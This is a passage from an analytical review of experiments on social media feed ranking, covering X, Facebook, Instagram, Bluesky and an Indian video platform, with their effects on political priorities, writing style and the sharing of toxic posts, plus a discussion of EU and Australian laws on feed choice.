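The second row is the most relevant to what people pay attention to. Participants ranked policy areas by priority, and the score measures how highly they placed issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching on the ranked feed raised the score by 4.7 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 8.7 points. The score seems to move in steps of about 33 points, so an increase of this size would appear if about one person in seven moved up one step.

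This is close to the agenda-setting that McCombs and Shaw described in 1972, with a feed in place of newspapers. People changed what they said mattered after the feed changed what it showed them, and random assignment makes it likely that the feed was the cause. But people can reorder their priorities without caring about fewer issues, as when immigration moves up someone's list and health care moves down.

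When the researchers switched ranking on, a combined measure of engagement with X also rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Participants' party loyalties and their feelings towards the other party didn't change, and the shift in opinions seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents.

Switching the ranked feed off changed nearly nothing. People who left it scored 0.9 points higher on Republican-favoured priorities than people who stayed, a difference well within the range of chance. A shortage of participants is unlikely to explain the null result, because this comparison had three times as many as the one that did find effects. Switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off moved them an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, also to the right, and the reported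 P value implies a margin of error of about 0.045 either way. The data therefore rule out a leftward shift from seven weeks without ranking as large as the rightward shift from seven weeks with it.

### Follows that stay, or people who differ?

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the ranked feed's lasting effect on which accounts people follow. For example, a ranked feed might show someone posts by a conservative activist they don't know, and the person might like the posts and follow the account. If the person later switches to the chronological feed, they will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts they follow.

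People whom the researchers switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists. The extension also recorded these people's chronological feeds, which they weren't using. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in those feeds than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

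The argument is based on small numbers. The researchers could see which accounts 2,387 participants followed, and only 556 of those participants had started on the chronological feed. In the raw data, the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the share who followed a conservative account amounts to about ten people. The finding about the content of chronological feeds depends on the participants who ran the extension at the end, and the researchers advise caution with results from that group.

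When researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook in 2018, political polarisation fell, which fits this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivating removes the followed accounts along with the ranking, whereas switching to a chronological feed leaves those accounts in place. But deactivating also removes everything else on Facebook, so the fall could have other causes, such as fewer arguments with relatives.

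The rival explanation is that the two sets of people differed from the start. X's default feed was the ranked one, so everyone on the chronological feed in July 2023 had chosen it. These users were a little older than the rest, more often white (82% against 77%) and college-educated (63% against 56%), and more likely to use X for serious news. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within each set, but it doesn't make the two sets alike. Perhaps people who pick their own feed react strongly to losing it, and the rest would hardly react to a change in either direction.

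To test this, the researchers reweighted each set of participants to match the other on age, education and the other characteristics they had measured, and the asymmetry remained. They also used those characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed, and found that people with a high predicted chance of choosing it didn't respond differently from people with a low one. They couldn't check for the effects of traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which they suggest might lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to respond differently to a ranked one.

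The table above gives some further support to the idea that effects persist. On priorities, Trump and Zelensky, the people who switched to the ranked feed ended up close to its long-standing users. The group that differed had chosen to avoid ranking and spent the summer without it. Persistence would produce this pattern if seven weeks on the ranked feed were enough to bring newcomers level with everyone else who had used it. If the newcomers were just unusually impressionable, there would be no particular reason for their views to stop shifting at that point. However, the newcomers and the long-standing users differ in age and education, which are both associated with political opinions, so the match could be a coincidence.

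The persistence account also has a problem. Twitter had been ranking posts since 2016, so many of the people on the chronological feed in 2023 had probably used the ranked feed before and left it. If its effects last, these people should already have been carrying some of them. Two possible explanations are that the ranking or the supply of posts had changed since they left, or that they had pruned the accounts they followed. Either way, the experiment measured the effect of returning to a ranked feed, or of using a new version of it, at least as much as the effect of using one for the first time.

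No one in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), reports that the effects "persist even after users return to a chronological feed". But the people who showed the effects were still on the ranked feed when they answered the second survey, and those who returned to a chronological feed had been using the ranked one since before the study began. A third stage, in which the newly switched users went back to the chronological feed for another seven weeks, would have tested persistence directly. It would also have dealt with the rival explanation, because the same people would have switched in both directions.

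### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. Ranking was the default on both platforms, so the experiment tested only the effect of switching it off.

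People who lost the ranked feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them. On both platforms, the chronological feed showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also showed them less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, and more from politically moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. The switch had no detectable effect on their polarisation, their other main political attitudes, or their political knowledge.

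Ranking increased political content on X, as it did in the Bluesky experiment by Brady's team, but reduced it on Facebook and Instagram. This may be because Facebook and Instagram have more engaging posts unrelated to politics, such as holiday photographs and wedding news, but neither the X experiment nor the Facebook and Instagram one tested this. Worries that ranking draws people away from public affairs and that it fills their feeds with politics could therefore both be right, on different platforms.

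The result for untrustworthy sources is less certain. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had changed Facebook's ranking around the election to limit misinformation, and that the change overlapped with the experiment. If so, Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that limited misinformation more than usual. Gauthier and colleagues note, as a limitation of their own study, that a platform can change its ranking during an experiment without the researchers knowing.

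People whose feeds had a larger share of political content learned no more about politics, possibly because they read fewer posts overall. To illustrate with invented numbers, if political posts rose from 10% to 12% of a person's feed while the person went from reading 100 posts a day to 70, they would read 8.4 political posts a day instead of 10.

On X, posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. Someone who switched to the chronological feed would therefore see fewer of these posts than before only if they cut their reading by more than about 58%. Engagement on X fell only slightly, and the fall may have been chance, so most people who switched probably saw more news in absolute terms.

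After the X experiment, the lack of political effects on Meta's platforms looks like weak evidence that feed ranking doesn't matter much politically, though it has often been cited as such. Switching ranking off had no political effect on X either, but switching it on did. Whether switching it on changed opinions on Facebook is unknown, because nobody has run that experiment there. By 2020 it would have been hard to find many Facebook users who had avoided the ranked feed.

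### Fewer posts from news organisations, but how many issues?

These results show who loses and who gains space when X ranks a feed, but neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Guess and colleagues report a measure of whether the feed then covers fewer issues.

We can roughly calculate the effective number from the first table by treating the five types of account as topics. The entropy of the five shares is about 1.33 in the chronological feed, which gives an effective number of 3.8 types, and about 1.24 in the ranked feed, which gives 3.4. The mix of accounts therefore narrowed by roughly a tenth, mainly because the share from entertainment accounts rose above half. These figures pool everybody's posts, so they don't show whether a typical person's own mix narrowed.

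They are also almost no guide to the range of subjects in a feed. News organisations often chase the same story, so a chronological feed full of news may contain twenty posts about a hurricane on the day it arrives. If posts by activists for gun rights, animal welfare and better buses replace fifteen of those, the feed covers more issues while its share of news falls sharply. The range of issues could just as easily shrink, if the activists are all posting about Trump and the lost news posts would have covered a water shortage, a bank merger and a change to the school year.

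The effect on discussion of particular institutions is just as uncertain. Such discussion might shrink, because news outlets lost the most space and their reporters sit through court hearings and school board meetings. But an activist who spends the summer attacking the prosecutors investigating Trump is also writing about an institution, and the share of posts from official accounts barely changed. A feed could therefore contain as much about courts as before, with more of it coming from people who want the reader to take a side. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, made a similar point about sources, telling Science Media Centre Spain that more radical voices fill the space that traditional media lose.

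The researchers recorded more than a quarter of a million posts. They could answer the question by sorting these into subjects with the same kind of software that labelled the posts' politics. Outsiders can't do this with the public data because Gauthier and colleagues removed the text of the posts to protect participants' privacy.

Posts from news organisations became more common again when people switched ranking off. Participants had kept following these organisations while on the ranked feed, and when they moved to the chronological feed, posts from liberal outlets rose by 0.50 standard deviations and posts from conservative outlets by 0.28. The asymmetry between switching ranking on and off therefore applies to people's opinions and the accounts they follow, but not to the posts they see, which change quickly in both directions.

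### What this means for laws on feeds

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what somebody will like or do. This version doesn't have to be the default or chronological, so a list of the most popular posts in the country would seem to qualify. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, in a first-instance ruling, ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had sued because the apps kept returning people to the ranked feed.

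On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Its provisions on feeds are called "My Feed, My Way". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Communications Minister Anika Wells said in September, in *My feed, My Way*, that platforms would have to send new and existing users a notification asking them to choose, as their default feed, either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow.

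The Act has a twelve-month transition period and gives the minister the power to decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. Wells had ruled out making the ranked feed opt-in, as The Nightly's *Social media laws* reported. Most experts would have preferred that approach, according to Pearlman (2026) in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*.

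The X experiment suggests that switching feeds affects different users differently. Both experiments tested what happens when someone who has used the ranked feed for years opts out. On X, such a person would soon see more posts from news organisations and fewer from strangers. Their opinions and priorities would probably stay the same, at least for the first couple of months, and the accounts they had discovered through the ranked feed would still fill part of the new one. Opting out would probably not reverse years of influence, but it has a better chance of showing people what they signed up for.

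When someone has already chosen a chronological feed, the law can prevent the app from switching them back to the ranked one, which is the kind of switch that had effects in the experiment. An app that returns to the ranked feed whenever it opens does to these users roughly what the researchers did to the 24%. It therefore matters whether an app keeps a user's setting, which was the issue in the Dutch ruling. Albanese and Wells say that platforms will have to respect the choice people make.

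New users are the hardest case and potentially the most important. If early exposure to a ranked feed shapes the list of accounts someone follows for years afterwards, the first feed matters more than any later switch, and offering a choice at sign-up could have a much larger effect than notifying people who joined long ago. But no participant in either experiment was new to the platform, a gap that Díaz Catalán also pointed out. A feed of followed accounts would also be empty for someone who follows nobody, so the platform will presumably suggest accounts to follow. If it picks them by predicted engagement, ranking will still shape whom new users follow.

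Much also depends on how many people would accept the offer. In 2023, only about a quarter of the participants were using X's chronological feed, although it was one tap away. A notification that makes everybody choose should lead more people to use it than a tab they have to notice for themselves, but how many more is unknown. Most people keep the default, so changing it, as the experts preferred, would have mattered more than the wording of a pop-up.

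The Australian option may not be chronological. The Nightly described it that way, but the government's statement specifies only whose posts the feed will contain, and GeekRadar notes that this leaves platforms free to decide the order. A platform could exclude posts from accounts a user doesn't follow and still rank the rest by predicted engagement, so a newspaper's posts might return to the feed but appear far down. Neither experiment tested such a feed, because both compared a fully ranked feed with a chronological one. The Australian option should bring back most of the news if the fall in news on X came mostly from adding posts by strangers. If it came mostly from pushing down outlets that people already followed, the law's effect will depend on the minister's rules on ordering.

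## Does exposure to a feed change what people write about?

Exposure to a feed may change what people write about, but Pal and colleagues, who argue this most directly, don't establish it. They matched users of three Bluesky feeds with similar non-users and concluded that the feeds had changed both how people wrote and what they wrote about. These feeds probably didn't rank posts by engagement. The evidence for a more formal style is fairly consistent, but the evidence that users turned away from dense or issue-bounded subjects consists of small, erratic differences in twelve topics, some of which may be mislabeled.

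### From television to feeds

The study starts from cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and other communication researchers developed in the 1970s to explain the influence of television. The theory holds that a single programme changes a viewer little, but years of heavy viewing have a larger effect because programmes repeat a similar picture of the world. In a process called mainstreaming, heavy viewers from different backgrounds drift towards the same outlook. In another, called resonance, television has more effect on people whose own lives match what they watch. For example, crime dramas would have more effect on a nightly viewer whose street has a lot of burglaries, because television and experience would both suggest that crime is common.

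People who are afraid to go out may watch more television as a result, so it is hard to tell whether television makes people afraid. Cause and effect are also hard to separate with feeds.

Pal and colleagues also draw on communication accommodation theory, which holds that people adjust their language towards the people they talk to. Much of the adjustment is in small words such as pronouns and articles, which writers rarely choose deliberately. Earlier research had found this convergence between people who reply to each other online. Pal and colleagues propose that a feed can have the same effect on readers who never talk to the people whose posts they read. They expected the News and Science feeds to pull everybody towards a common informational style, as in mainstreaming, and the Blacksky feed, which centres on Black users, to deepen the style of an existing community, as in resonance.

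### How the comparison worked

The data came from a collection that Andrea Failla and Giulio Rossetti published. Their 2024 paper, *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight*, reports that it holds 235 million posts from February 2023 to March 2024, written by about 4 million accounts, or roughly 81% of everyone registered. It also includes the output of eleven custom feeds.

Pal and colleagues treated the date of a person's first visible reaction to a feed, or first post in it, as the exposure date. They used everything the person wrote before that date (at least 30 days' worth) as the baseline and everything afterwards as the outcome.

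People who never engaged with a feed have no exposure date, so the researchers gave each of them a placebo date drawn at random from the distribution of real dates. They then matched exposed and unexposed users within fifteen groups, each made up of people with a similar estimated likelihood of engaging. This left 66,113 exposed users for News, 94,886 for Blacksky and 56,355 for Science, each with a slightly larger comparison group.

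The matching worked well on the traits the researchers measured. For News, it reduced the largest gap between the groups on any trait from 1.375 standard deviations to 0.130. Only Blacksky still had gaps above the researchers' limit of 0.15, on six traits.

### The reported changes in style

The table gives the main differences after exposure as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means the average exposed user scored higher than about two-thirds of the comparison group.

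| | News | Blacksky | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the feed in style | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Similarity to the feed in meaning | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Repetition of words | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Letters per word | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Coleman-Liau index | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Analytical rather than narrative style | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Internet slang ("netspeak") | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.20 |

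Pal and colleagues measured style by counting pronouns, other function words, and references to the past, present and future, then comparing each user's use of them with the average across the feed's posts. They measured meaning with a language model that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts on similar subjects get similar lists, and again compared each user's average with the feed's.

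Users exposed to the News feed wrote 47% less netspeak than the comparison group. The reduction was 32% for Blacksky and 38% for Science. Exposed users also used "I" less and "they" more, and words about causes were 12% to 20% more common. The researchers describe the pattern as "syntactically denser, more structured writing".

The Coleman-Liau index points the same way. It uses letters per word and words per sentence to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs, so a higher score means harder text, although the paper treats it as a sign of more readable text. Only the analytical style index points the other way, falling slightly for all three feeds. It adds articles and prepositions and subtracts pronouns, auxiliary verbs and a few other kinds of word.

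By most of the study's measures, people's writing became denser in form after exposure. The researchers concluded from the topics that people were moving away from "rhetorically dense" discourse. Both could be true, but "rhetorically dense" describes form, and the measures of form mostly show the opposite change.

### Were these ranked feeds?

A Bluesky custom feed is a small web service. AT Protocol's *Custom Feeds* explains that the feed's server receives a request from a user's server and sends back a list of posts, which Bluesky's software turns into the posts people see. Southern Fried Science's *a quick and dirty guide to making custom feeds on bluesky* describes the usual steps in building a feed: choosing whose posts to draw on, filtering some out and setting the order.

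Feed builders can personalise a feed by predicting what each reader will like, but hardly any did during the period of Pal's study. Balduf and colleagues (2024) surveyed Bluesky's feeds in April 2024, a month after Pal's data end, and found that only 0.09% were personalised. Most builders used a free tool called SkyFeed, which matches keywords. But *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* reports that in 2026 a personalised feed called For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky.

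None of the three feeds in the study seems to have worked like For You:

- **Science.** Bossett, in *bsky-feeds*, the published code for the feed, describes a filter that picks up posts with a test-tube emoji by people on a set of lists. Volunteers checked contributors' credentials before adding them, a rule they introduced after a flat-earther and a climate change denier tried to post, as American Scientist's *The Burgeoning Bluesky Science Community* (2024) reports. The feed shows everyone the same posts, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026). Bossett's page doesn't give their order, but it lists a separate feed, called Discourse, that ranks posts by number of replies.
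- **Blacksky.** People who identify as Black could ask to join, and everything they posted then went into the feed. Blacksky's documentation describes the feed as "chronologically ordered", with moderators and filters deciding what stays in. The page has no date, so it may not describe the feed as it was in 2023. A separate feed called Blacksky: Trending exists for people who want the popular posts.
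- **News.** This feed carried headlines from 75 accounts of verified news organisations. Its order is the least certain of the three. The person who maintains it also runs a feed that Bluesky Feeds' *Trending News* lists separately, which suggests that the plain version wasn't sorted by popularity.

People selected the sources for these feeds, and a simple rule selected the posts, probably newest first. Pal and colleagues present their work as evidence about "algorithmic feed ranking", but using one of these feeds is more like subscribing to a magazine than opening TikTok. Both groups also had the same chronological feed by default and could open Discover, Bluesky's own feed of trending posts, so the unexposed users weren't a ranking-free comparison group.

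### Who had seen the feed?

A like doesn't show where somebody found a post. A person who follows the *New York Times* on Bluesky and likes one of its headlines in the Following feed would count as exposed to the News feed if that headline also appeared in News. One feed builder interviewed for *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* described the same problem. The builder could see that a user had liked a post and had opened the feed at about that time, but couldn't tell whether the like had happened in the feed until Bluesky recently began sending builders more detailed data.

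Pal and colleagues began with 368,513 people whom they counted as exposed to one of three feeds, but most of these people had probably not bookmarked the feed. Failla and Rossetti found only 1,314 people who had bookmarked the News feed, 2,590 for Blacksky and 4,506 for Science. Even if all of them ended up in the matched samples, they would make up only 2%, 3% and 8% of the exposed users in those samples. Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *Bluesky*, found that only 139,033 of about 5 million users had publicly liked any custom feed by May 2024.

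These figures understate how much the feeds were used. The "bookmarks" in the dataset are public likes of a feed. The list of feeds that a user has pinned to the home screen is private, and many readers never like the feeds they read. The Science feed was getting more than 100,000 visits a day in February 2024, according to American Scientist. Using likes to measure exposure also misclassifies silent readers as unexposed.

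The "exposed" group for News is therefore better described as people who had reacted to a post from one of 75 news organisations. It isn't surprising that these people later write more like news organisations, and the feed may not have contributed.

### Twelve topics out of 293

Pal and colleagues report the twelve of their 293 topics that changed significantly for at least two feeds. A language model suggested a label for each topic, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. The directions below follow the published t-values, which measure the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty. A dash means no significant change.

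| Topic label | Some of its keywords | News | Blacksky | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary vocabulary | craven, jedburgh, torpidity, praxis | fell | fell | fell |
| Energy ethics | valueless, plagiarism, renewable, electricity | fell | fell | fell |
| Book censorship | brooklyn, audiobooks, teenager, eligible | fell | fell | – |
| Greater China affairs | taiwan, hong kong, tibet | fell | fell | – |
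| Debate language | unfair, hater, haha, imo | fell | fell | – |
| Predictive models | predict, models, answer | fell | – | fell |
| Indiana teaching incident | yeeting, upload, indiana | – | fell | fell |
| Literary fandom | worldcon, ballot, chengdu | rose | rose | – |
| Financial affairs | looting, loans, acquisition | rose | fell | rose |
| Fact checking | facts, logic, math | rose | fell | fell |
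| Capitalism and labour precarity | precarity, uber, subsidize | fell | rose | – |
| Turkey pardon | white house, turkey | – | fell | rose |

The researchers say that the fading topics involve particular institutions, ornate styles or criticism of social structures, but several of the reported topics don't fit this description. Literary fandom concerns a particular institution, the body that runs the Hugo Awards for science fiction, yet it is the only reported topic that rose for two feeds without falling for the third. Talk about capitalism and insecure work, a clear case of structural criticism, rose among Blacksky users. The paper doesn't report how the other 281 topics moved, so they might support the researchers' description or contradict it.

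Some of the labels also look doubtful. The keywords "plagiarism", "electricity", "valueless" and "harming" fit complaints about AI image generators better than a discussion of energy policy. "Craven" and "Jedburgh" are the surnames of the two main characters in *Edge of Darkness*, a 1985 BBC thriller, so at least some of the "literary vocabulary" may come from people talking about television. The book censorship keywords match Brooklyn Public Library's offer of free e-books and audiobooks to American teenagers in response to book bans, so a fall in that topic could mean that fewer people passed on the offer. A drop in "haha" and "imo" is at least as likely to reflect the general decline in slang as a loss of interest in argument. Reading the posts behind each label would settle these doubts.

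With a 5% threshold, the probability that a topic with no real change looks significant for at least two of three feeds is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.00725. Across 293 topics, that is about two false alarms, far fewer than the twelve topics that passed. But this calculation assumes the three tests were independent, and they weren't, because the same person could engage with more than one feed and the same non-user could serve in all three comparison groups. If the tests overlapped completely, a false alarm in one would be a false alarm in all of them, and about fifteen topics would pass by chance. The expected number of false alarms is somewhere between two and fifteen, so some of the twelve are probably real differences, but nobody can tell which.

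A share of posts can't fall by more than 100%, but the topic table shows energy ethics falling by 2,613% for News and literary vocabulary by 1,968%. The researchers define their percentages as the gap between the groups divided by the comparison group's average, which for a share can't go below −100%. Perhaps they divided by the comparison group's change over time instead. That change can be very close to zero, and dividing by it can turn even a small gap into thousands of per cent.

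The raw differences are tiny where the paper gives them. For the Science feed, posts about energy fell by 7 in a million. The topic analysis used at most 20,000 users per feed and 100 posts per user in each period, or two million posts, so this difference amounts to at most 14 posts. If the researchers averaged each user's share of posts on a topic, a single user could affect the result even more. The typical person who posts on Bluesky had written eight posts in the whole dataset. In a group of 10,000, one such person with a single post about energy would raise the group's average by 12.5 in a million, more than the entire difference.

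Some of the table's significance stars don't match its t-values. Turkey pardons in News has three stars, the strongest level, but its t-value of −0.94 isn't close to significant. Literary fandom in News has no stars, despite a t-value of 3.12. Going by the t-values, all twelve topics still qualify, so the stars may just be misprints. The effect sizes are harder to explain. The fall in literary vocabulary for News has a d of 1.02, a very large effect that would produce a t-value of about 72 with 10,000 people in each group. The table gives 3.67, about what one would expect with 26 people in each group. Maybe the tests compared averages for bands of users, or included only the few people who had written about a topic.

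### Different writing, or more of it?

Several style measures depend on how much a person writes. For example, the repetition score is the share of a person's words that they have already used in their text. Someone who posts a single five-word sentence will usually score 0, while someone who writes 10,000 words might score 0.8 without being a more repetitive writer, because they will reuse words like "the" hundreds of times.

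Closeness to a feed's average has the same problem. Suppose each of a user's posts has a similarity of *s* to the feed's average, and the posts otherwise differ from one another at random. Averaging *n* of them cancels out much of the random part, so the similarity of the user's average to the feed's is

s / √(s² + (1 − s²)/n)

If *s* is 0.2, a person with 10 posts scores 0.54 and a person with 100 posts scores 0.90, even though their posts are equally similar to the feed's. The effect is weaker in practice because real people return to the same subjects, but posting more still raises the score, and Pal and colleagues interpret a higher score as convergence. They matched people on how often they had posted before the exposure date, but those people may not have posted equally often afterwards.

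There is good reason to think they didn't. A user in the exposed group was certainly on Bluesky on the exposure date, because they liked or reposted something that day, but a placebo date can fall in a week when the person had already stopped using the site. This matters a lot on Bluesky, where Failla and Rossetti found that half of the people who ever posted had less than 50 days between their first and last posts.

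The figures for word length suggest that many people in the comparison group had stopped posting. According to the paper, exposed users' words were 78% longer for News, 68% longer for Blacksky and 93% longer for Science. English words in casual writing average four or five letters, so a 93% increase would take the average to eight or nine, which is implausible. The figures make sense if the software gave a word length of 0 to people who wrote nothing after the date. For example, if 64% of the exposed Blacksky users and 38% of the comparison users had written something, and everybody's words were equally long, the apparent increase in word length would be 68% with a d of about 0.54, which nearly matches the paper's 68% and 0.53.

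This is only an inference. The researchers excluded users "with no posting activity in either period", which could mean people who were silent in both periods or people who were silent in one. If they excluded only people who were silent in both, the word-length results measure who was still posting. If they also excluded people who were silent in one, the results show a real change in vocabulary, though perhaps a slight one. A 93% increase in word length could be a small fraction of a letter if the percentages refer to changes over time, as they may in the topic table.

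The decline in netspeak is more credible, because its size is plausible and it doesn't automatically grow when a person writes more. But it happened with all three feeds, which are very different from one another. People who read a lot of news headlines might write "lol" less because headlines don't contain it. The most frequent words in the Blacksky feed, however, include "love", "feel", "life" and "shit", which sound more like conversation than formal prose, so Blacksky's users should have stayed informal if people copied the feed they read.

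Pal and colleagues suggest that curated feeds on any subject set a common norm. A simpler explanation is that people who react to posts in popular feeds are settling into Bluesky, and settled members write differently from people who are gradually leaving.

The study's last analysis compared exposed users with one another. For all three feeds, users who had reposted more of a feed's content ended up closer to its average, after adjusting for where each user started. Users who wrote more original posts moved closer to Blacksky and Science but further from News. The reposting result looks like a dose-response pattern, in which more exposure produces more change, but enthusiasm could cause both the reposting and the shift in writing. The Blacksky result is also partly circular, because everything its members wrote went into the feed and so helped form the average they were compared with.

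### Events and changing interests

People often come to a feed because something has already caught their interest. Failla and Rossetti found that 516 of the 1,314 bookmarks of the News feed were from October 2023, including 126 on one day, and suggested that the conflict in Gaza explained this. Quelle and Bovet found very few Bluesky posts about Israel and Palestine before 7 October that year and up to 18,000 a day afterwards. Someone who began liking headlines in October probably started writing about the war too, with or without the News feed, and matching users on what they wrote in September can't correct for that.

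Several of the twelve topics are also tied to dates. The White House pardons a turkey each November. The Hugo dispute broke out in January 2024, when people learned from voting figures that the organisers of the 2023 awards in Chengdu had ruled out several authors without explanation. The "after" period includes the turkey pardon for a user whose exposure date was in October, but not for one whose date was 1 December.

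The comparison therefore works only if real and placebo dates are spread over the calendar in the same way. The researchers checked this with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.05 for Blacksky, 0.12 for News and 0.19 for Science. For Science, this means that at some point the share of people whose dates had passed differed by 19 percentage points between the two groups. The researchers report that these gaps are not statistically significant, but with more than 50,000 people in each group, any gap above about one percentage point would be. Perhaps they ran the test on a smaller set of numbers, such as weekly totals. If the dates did differ this much, the groups had different news to write about after their dates. If real exposure dates were slightly later than placebo dates, discussion of turkey pardons would tend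 to fall and discussion of the Hugo dispute would tend to rise, as both did for Blacksky.

Pal and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say their design "does not establish true causality", that three feeds on one young platform may not represent others, and that the effects might fade or grow after March 2024. They also warn against treating changes in language as harmful in themselves, since people may want to sound like a community they have joined. Their sentence about dense, issue-bounded discourse goes further than these caveats allow, especially where they claim that the pull occurs "regardless of feed identity".

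The study's clearest result about subjects suggests that a feed may lead people to write more about its subject rather than less. If the posts of Science feed users did become closer in meaning to the feed, those users moved towards a specific subject. The dataset also contains GreenSky, a feed about climate, and BookSky, a feed about books. By the researchers' own theory, people who read those feeds should write more about energy and books.

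### A test that would settle it

Existing data could resolve some of the doubts. Researchers could take the same number of words from each person before and after the date, and drop anyone who wrote too little in either period. They could restrict the exposed group to people who bookmarked a feed, and compare each person's activity before and after, as Failla and Rossetti proposed when they released the dataset. They could also check whether Science users moved closer to the News feed's average. If these users moved about as much towards the News feed, which they hadn't used, as towards the Science feed, then exposure to the Science feed can't explain the change.

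None of this would account for interests that were already changing, which only random assignment can do. It also wouldn't measure the effect of ranking. A randomized experiment that addressed both would need at least three groups of Bluesky users. Two would get a new feed drawn from the same pool of posts, with one group seeing the newest first and the other seeing the posts that a model predicts they will react to. The third would get no new feed. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of ranking, and comparing the chronological group with the third would show the effect of the feed's content.

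The researchers' own server would answer each request for the feed, so they would know who opened it, when, and which posts it sent, and wouldn't have to infer exposure from likes. Before starting, they would need to decide how to measure dense, issue-bounded and institution-specific writing, and they should count both the number of such posts and their share of all posts. People who stop posting should stay in the analysis, since causing people to stop is also an effect. Cultivation is supposed to be slow, so the experiment should last for months.

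An experiment of this kind needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. With groups the size of those in the Bluesky experiment by Brady's team, researchers could expect to detect differences of about 0.15 standard deviations, smaller than any difference in similarity that Pal and colleagues reported.

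## Do feeds teach people what to post and share?

A feed could change what people post in two ways. People may repeat the kind of thing the feed shows them, which Pal and colleagues looked for on Bluesky. Or they may notice which of their own posts get seen and liked, and write more posts like those. Experiments on repetition mostly find small effects or none. There is better evidence that rewards such as views and likes affect what people post, especially for newspapers and politicians, but most of it concerns hostility and outrage. The two studies that counted posts about public issues found that rewards can increase the number of those posts.

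### Random posts for two million people

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on TipTop, a pseudonym for an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. Influencers create most of the posts, and other users view them and pass them on, often through WhatsApp, so the experiment measures what people share, not what they write.

TipTop's ranking system represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers based on their past engagement. It uses this list to choose which posts to show them. In February 2023 the platform replaced the list for about 2 million randomly chosen users with random numbers close to the average, so that their feeds no longer reflected their past activity. Another 6 million users, also chosen at random, kept their personalised feeds. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but didn't know they were in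 one.

Kalra analysed 231,814 of these people, all Hindi-language users who had been active before the experiment. Google's Perspective software identified toxic posts, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to make people leave a discussion. Most of the toxic political posts attacked Muslims.

| Over one month | Effect of random posts |
|---|---|
| Time spent on the platform | −35% |
| Posts viewed | −14% |
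| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | +18% |

If people had shared a fixed fraction of the toxic posts they saw, sharing would have fallen by 27% too. It fell by less because people became more likely to share each toxic post they saw, by a reported 18%. The averages in the table imply a rise of about 10% (0.80 / 0.73 = 1.10), so the 18% presumably averages each person's own rate. Toxic posts fell by 0.64 percentage points as a proportion of what people saw but rose by 0.12 points as a proportion of what they shared. If people were imitating what they saw, the second proportion would have fallen too.

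Random selection reduced toxic posts for people who had been seeing many of them and increased them for people who had been seeing few. The fifth of users with the most toxic feeds beforehand saw 49% fewer toxic posts and shared 34% fewer. The fifth with the least toxic feeds saw about 13 a month instead of 10, a 30% increase, but did not share more of them, which is the study's best evidence that tastes are stable. Surveys of more than 8,000 users after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and were precise enough to rule out a gap of five percentage points.

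Kalra also built a model in which the toxic proportion of a person's shares, *s*, depends on the toxic proportion of the feed, *q*, and the proportion that would suit the person's own taste, *p*:

s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

The parameter θ measures how much people's sharing depends on their feed rather than their taste, from 0 (only taste matters) to 1 (only the feed matters). Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts lowers toxic sharing by 0.16%, so θ is 0.16. At that value, halving the toxic proportion of someone's feed would reduce the toxic proportion of their shares by only about 10%.

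The raw results deserve more weight than this estimate. Kalra explains that the experiment can't measure θ directly, because the random feeds all contained about the same proportion of toxic posts. The model also assumes that users' tastes, *p*, never change, so it can't show that they are stable.

Kalra describes users as seeking out the posts they like, but they can't have done much of this through search, which supplied only 0.004% of the posts people shared. They may have been keeping up a habit. Someone who sends the family WhatsApp group one angry political post a day can still find one in a feed that contains half as many. But the feed still affected what people shared, since toxic sharing fell by a fifth.

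### Hiding toxic posts

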